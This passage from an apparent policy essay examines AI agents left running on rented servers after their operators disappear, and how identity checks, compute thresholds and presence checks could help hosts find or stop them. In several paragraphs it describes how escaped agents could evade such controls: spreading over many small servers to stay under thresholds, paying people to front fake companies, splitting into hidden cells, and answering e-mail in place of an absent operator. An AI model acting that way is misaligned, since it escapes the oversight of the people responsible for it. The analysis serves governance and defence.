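| Agent's own log | Whoever can read the disk | Sometimes a name in the instructions | Questions to the operator that nobody answered |

Most of the evidence in the last column is weak. The agent's log comes closest to direct evidence of the operator's absence, because it can show, for example, 40 unanswered requests for permission. But few people have access to that log, and an agent with broad permissions may never ask.

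If a ledger trail leads to a verified exchange customer, someone who has the customer's name can look for a death notice or telephone the family. This can reveal that the operator has died, even though the payments themselves don't. The search costs far more than the server does, and it identifies only operators who have died. An operator who has simply lost interest has to be asked.

If a host e-mails its customers, silence is weak evidence that an agent is abandoned when most customers are still present. Suppose that 1,000 anonymous servers run agents and 20 of those agents are abandoned. The host asks every customer to reply within a month. The 20 customers who abandoned their agents don't reply, and neither do 15 per cent of the other 980, who gave a throwaway address or don't read notices. Of the 167 silent customers, 147 are still there. A reply doesn't prove that the customer is present,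 because an agent with access to the mailbox might have sent it.

Pausing the server is a better test, because an agent can't answer while it is switched off. The host keeps the disk and waits to see whether anyone complains. Living customers who depend on the server will usually notice within days, though the pause does them some harm. A complaint could still come from a copy of the agent on another machine, or from someone who uses the agent but knows no more than the host about who runs it.

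## Whether hosts should have to identify their customers

The main argument for making hosts carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks before they rent anything out is that when an anonymous customer stops answering e-mail, the host has nobody else to ask. If the host had checked the customer's passport at signup, it could telephone, look for a death notice or write to an executor. If the server had started sending spam, the police could visit the customer's home.

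Another argument for identifying customers concerns AI agents that rent servers for themselves. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, urged the American government to require companies that rent out AI computing to verify their customers, as banks must. In a footnote, they point out that the customer could be an AI agent, such as one that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more machines to run its copies. They propose that providers confirm that whoever obtains computing is a legitimate legal entity, which a program is not.

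These arguments apply to different kinds of abandoned agents. A customer's name on file helps explain a server that was already running when its operator disappeared. A refusal at signup affects an agent that tries to rent a second server or replace one that is about to close. The models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested in 2025 failed identity checks, so a refusal would probably have stopped them. But most forgotten agents probably never try to rent anything, so a check at signup would not affect how long they run.

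### Checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim wanted the checks only for customers whose projects use more than a set number of calculations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills. The government would set the threshold, starting at about the amount used to train models like OpenAI's GPT-4. They cite an estimate that this training cost $50 million. A $5-a-month server would take more than 800,000 years to cost that much, and an agent's own rented graphics chip, at $48 a day, would take nearly 2,900.

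They left small customers out on purpose, arguing that a threshold low enough to catch every AI model would mean collecting too much information to be useful and burdening the whole industry. They also left out the computing used to run models, which is the only kind most agents need.

Cost is a large part of the reason. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 to comply with rules against financial crime. A host that sells $5 servers can afford an identity check much less easily than a company that trains a $50 million model. If a check cost $2, it would take 40 per cent of the first month's payment, and many customers of hosts like MaxiDed stayed for only one short term.

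Customers may also try to evade thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected customers to do the same with computing, and wanted providers to look for single customers posing as several. An escaped agent with copies on a thousand small servers would stay under the threshold without trying, as would a forgotten agent on one server.

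Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed a wider role for providers, who would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules by cutting customers off. They argue that a provider could probably tell from billing and hardware data alone, without reading the customer's code, whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computing it had used. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling a worm-like AI system. But they focused on workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An agent that calls a model elsewhere does very little computing on the host's machine, so a test based on the type and amount of computing would not detect it.

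The United States has since adopted a size threshold, though for export control. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. Suppliers must ask overseas data centres whether they have such customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

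The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers may now need to know about their customers' customers. If a government required the same of ordinary hosting companies, the requirement would address the resale chains in which the upstream company knows only the reseller. The current rule does not affect an abandoned agent on a small server, which has no such chips, or an agent that rents a single chip.

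### A proposal that would have covered small servers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, was much broader. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The identity checks had no size threshold, unlike a separate part of the rule on training large AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* calls the proposed definition of a cloud service "intentionally expansive". The definition covers any processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose, including virtualised services, so a $5 virtual server would have counted.

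Under the proposal, a server running an abandoned agent would have had a verified name behind it if a foreigner had rented it from an American company, whatever currency they paid in. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American services, but not American customers or small hosts abroad that own their machines. Its legal basis was an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order covers verifying customers both when they open an account and while they keep one, so the government could have asked for repeated checks as well as one at signup.

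No final rule seems to have followed. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert still lists the proposal as "processing consultation", with no later event. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also lists it as not enacted, though the entry's summary is based on a copy of the text from March 2025. In January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the section on AI training, but the 2021 order did not depend on it. The same bureau issued the November 2026 export rule, which gives the government another way to control only some very large foreign customers.

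The consultation brought out most of the practical objections. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definitions were too broad and that the record held little evidence the rule would work. Its members would have paid for the checks, but the objection about evidence is fair, because no country had published measurements from before and after such a rule. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that worked through valid accounts. ITIF also feared that paperwork would draw money and staff away from finding attacks.

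The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes in which a cloud company watches for abuse and acts on it would do more than identity checks. That may well be right for cybercrime. An abuse programme would also find an abandoned agent that had started sending spam, whoever had rented the server, but it would miss one that only watches prices. An identity check would find neither agent, but the host would know whom to ask about both.

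### Where customers go when checks arrive

India has required hosts to identify their customers since 2022, including customers who rent small servers. That April its computer emergency team, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies, virtual server providers and VPN services to record each customer's validated name, address and contact number, along with how long the customer is hiring the service and why. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

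ExpressVPN responded in June 2022 by announcing that it was removing its servers from India, and Surfshark and NordVPN made similar announcements within weeks. ExpressVPN and Surfshark kept selling Indian internet addresses, using machines in countries such as Singapore and Britain. Customers could still buy an Indian address that was not linked to their names, but the Indian authorities no longer had a machine in India to inspect.

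This is good evidence that a rule requiring identity checks can push out companies that sell secrecy. It is weaker evidence about hosting in general, because a VPN company loses most of what it sells when it keeps a list of customers' names, and an ordinary host does not. Amazon Web Services, for example, opened a second group of Indian data centres, in Hyderabad, that November. Privacy-focused hosts are probably more like the VPN companies, but nobody seems to have counted how many anonymous virtual servers left India or where their customers went. If an agent is abandoned on a virtual server that stayed in India, the host's records should now include the customer's name, a declared purpose and a planned end date. The directions don't require the host to check those records when the customer stops responding.

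Russia goes further. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that hosts outside an official register have been barred from operating there since February 2024. Registered hosts must identify their customers and can currently do so in six ways, including by a transfer from the customer's account at a Russian bank. The payment then serves as the identity check, much as card payments do informally elsewhere. According to CNews, the digital ministry proposed in July 2026 to keep only three methods: the state services portal, the state biometric system, or a visit to the host's office with a passport.

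The hosts objected on behalf of their foreign customers, who make up 5 to 15 per cent of the total. One participant in the talks predicted that customers would leave for hosts abroad, which ask for less proof of identity and accept cryptocurrency. That prediction comes from companies that stand to lose the business. The register grew from 566 entries at the time of The Insider's article to 584 on 8 July 2026, but it lists hosts, so it doesn't show whether customers left.

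Some governments want displacement in the opposite direction, toward law-abiding hosts. The bulletproof hosting guide that CISA and its partners published in November 2025 recommends that internet providers develop their own ability to know their customers, and that they filter out known bad addresses while taking care not to harm legitimate ones. The advice is voluntary and aims to "force cybercriminals to rely on legitimate providers" that comply with legal processes, as quoted in Independent Banker's *CISA shares mitigation tips for ‘bulletproof’ cybercrimes* (2025). An active criminal whose host becomes useless can rent elsewhere, but an agent whose operator has gone stays on the filtered network, still running but cut off from much of the internet. If the upstream company drops the host altogether, the agent stops.

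Decentralized markets are the hardest case because they have no central company that could be required to identify customers. A law could bind the individual machine owners, but an owner sees only the customer's blockchain account and may live in a country without the rule. Heim and colleagues accepted that even their scheme for large customers needed many countries to join, or the activity would move to countries with laxer rules.

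People who worry about escaped agents disagree about how much such a rule could achieve. Optimists accept that stopping agents from earning money through crime is hard, but think stopping them from spending it on computing is relatively easy. They argue that a group of agents becomes easier to detect as it does more work. Pessimists reply that gaming and data-centre chips are already spread around the world, with sellers who ask few questions. They say agents could pay people to collect hardware from shops or front a fake start-up, and could split into separate cells so that finding one would not expose the rest. In their view, agents would need only one permissive country to get around the rule.

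Even the pessimists expect that governments could keep such agents away from most of the world's chips, because leading models are so large. A model whose files take up 5 terabytes needs at least eight machines with eight H100 chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $3,000 a day, which is difficult to hide and even more difficult to earn. The tactics the pessimists describe also require an agent that is trying to stay hidden. An abandoned agent that still sorts a dead man's mail has no fake start-up and most likely isn't looking for new hosting.

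Where a market has no company to regulate, governments can still regulate the firms that handle the money. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will bar banks, crypto exchanges and other firms that hold or move crypto for customers from keeping anonymous accounts, including crypto accounts that hide transactions. More payments should then be traceable to a verified customer of a European exchange, which would help investigators find the person behind an abandoned agent. The regulation places no duties on hosts, however, and people can still keep coins in a wallet whose keys they hold themselves. It would also hardly change how long an agent runs, because the host keeps any money already paid and an agent that holds its own keys can still spend what it has.

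### Privacy and false names

Identity checks would do the most harm to lawful customers who need anonymity, such as dissidents, journalists' sources and people hiding from a violent partner. Russian proposals show why they might worry. The Insider describes draft amendments that would forbid hosts from serving sites and systems that give Russians access to blocked material. Under plans SecurityLab reported in October 2026, a customer on the communications regulator's list could not rent new capacity from any other Russian host. A register of who rents which server would help a host trace an abandoned agent, but it would also help that regulator find someone running a VPN for their neighbours.

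The usual reply is that an independent body could verify the customer, give the host only a token, and release the name on a court order. This resembles the licence plates that Zittrain proposed for agents. It protects customers from a careless or curious host, and from hackers who break into one. It does little for a dissident who fears the court that would issue the order, unless the body is in another country and refuses to comply. For contacting the customer behind an abandoned agent, the arrangement works almost as well as a name in the host's files, since the body could pass on a message without revealing the name.

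*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the reasoning behind KYC rules across the AI industry. It argues that such a rule is justified only if a specific kind of transaction carries a higher risk, no milder measure would address that risk, and companies can detect those transactions without collecting or misusing extra information. The essay expresses doubt that regulators could distinguish dangerous cyber work from routine work, and recommends that they first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security. It accepts identity checks in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems.

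Cato's argument applies well to renting small servers, because almost everyone who rents one is harmless. But heavier penalties, Cato's first alternative, have no effect on an operator who has died or forgotten the agent. The case for identifying these operators depends on how much harm their agents do, and there is little evidence about that so far. If most of the agents only waste electricity and a few dollars, checking every customer's identity to find their operators is hard to justify.

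Identity checks can also fail because customers can buy or forge documents. First VPN's administrator, for example, bought his servers under invented names. This is a serious problem with criminals but much less of one with most people who abandon agents. Someone who rents a server to track flight prices and expects to be around next year has no reason to forge a passport. So checks would be most reliable for harmless customers, whose loss of privacy also matters most.

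### Confirming that somebody is still there

Every rule discussed so far would, if it worked, give the host its customer's name. Suppose that an operator shows a passport, prepays five years of hosting in cryptocurrency and dies a month later. The host has a verified customer with a large balance and no reason to look the customer up, so the agent runs for exactly as long as it would have without the check. Of the three parts of the payment-based ownership signal, the passport check restores identity and may improve contact, but it has no effect on continuity.

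Banks monitor accounts as well as checking identities, and Egan and Heim proposed that computing providers do the same. Their monitoring would look for changes, such as a customer buying far more computing than expected or using it for something else. An abandoned agent is more likely to stand out because its activity stays the same. Banks have separate rules for inactive accounts. In the United States, an account that shows no sign of its owner for a few years, often three to five, becomes dormant, and the bank must try to reach the owner before handing the money to the state. States differ on whether an automatic payment counts as a sign of the owner. A dormancy rule for servers would raise the same question, since many abandoned agents keep running only because payments are automatic.

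Russia has introduced a recurring identity check, though for domain names rather than hosting. From September 2026, vc.ru reports, owners of .ru, .рф and .su domains must confirm their identity through the state portal for any action on the domain, including renewal. If the owner is gone, the domain should lapse at its next renewal unless somebody else can log in as the owner, but this doesn't affect an agent that needs no domain.

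The earlier example can be used to work out the effect of a similar rule for servers. In that example, operators abandon 950 agents a month on ordinary hosting and 50 in the anonymous segment, and one of those 50 funds itself for 60 months. A passport check at signup would not change the number of abandoned agents running. If every host instead made its customers confirm their presence once a year and switched off those who didn't, the next check would come, on average, six months after an operator left.

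- The number of self-funding agents running in the segment falls from 60 to about 6.
- The other 49 anonymous agents a month lose only about four days each, because their balances usually run out first.
- On ordinary hosting, at most 950 × 6 = 5,700 abandoned agents are running, down from 8,550.

The yearly check removes about 60 agents from the anonymous segment and at least 2,850 from ordinary hosting. Ordinary hosts, which already have their customers' names, would gain the most from asking whether those customers are still there. The result assumes that an abandoned agent lasts an average of nine months on ordinary hosting. If the true average were three months, the check would remove far fewer there.

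A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 also concerns ordinary hosting. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Those standards would cover an agent that a former employee left running on a company account, if anyone judged it dangerous, but not one on a server rented with cryptocurrency outside any such network.

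A yearly check that a customer is still around is more useful if it is hard for an agent to pass. An agent may be able to answer e-mail or log in for its operator, but a physical security key would be harder for it, because someone has to touch the device. The customer could register a key at signup and touch it once a year. The host would learn that whoever holds the key is still around without learning their name, so a dissident could still use the server. But people lose keys, and a customer who has given no name has few other ways to prove that the server is theirs.
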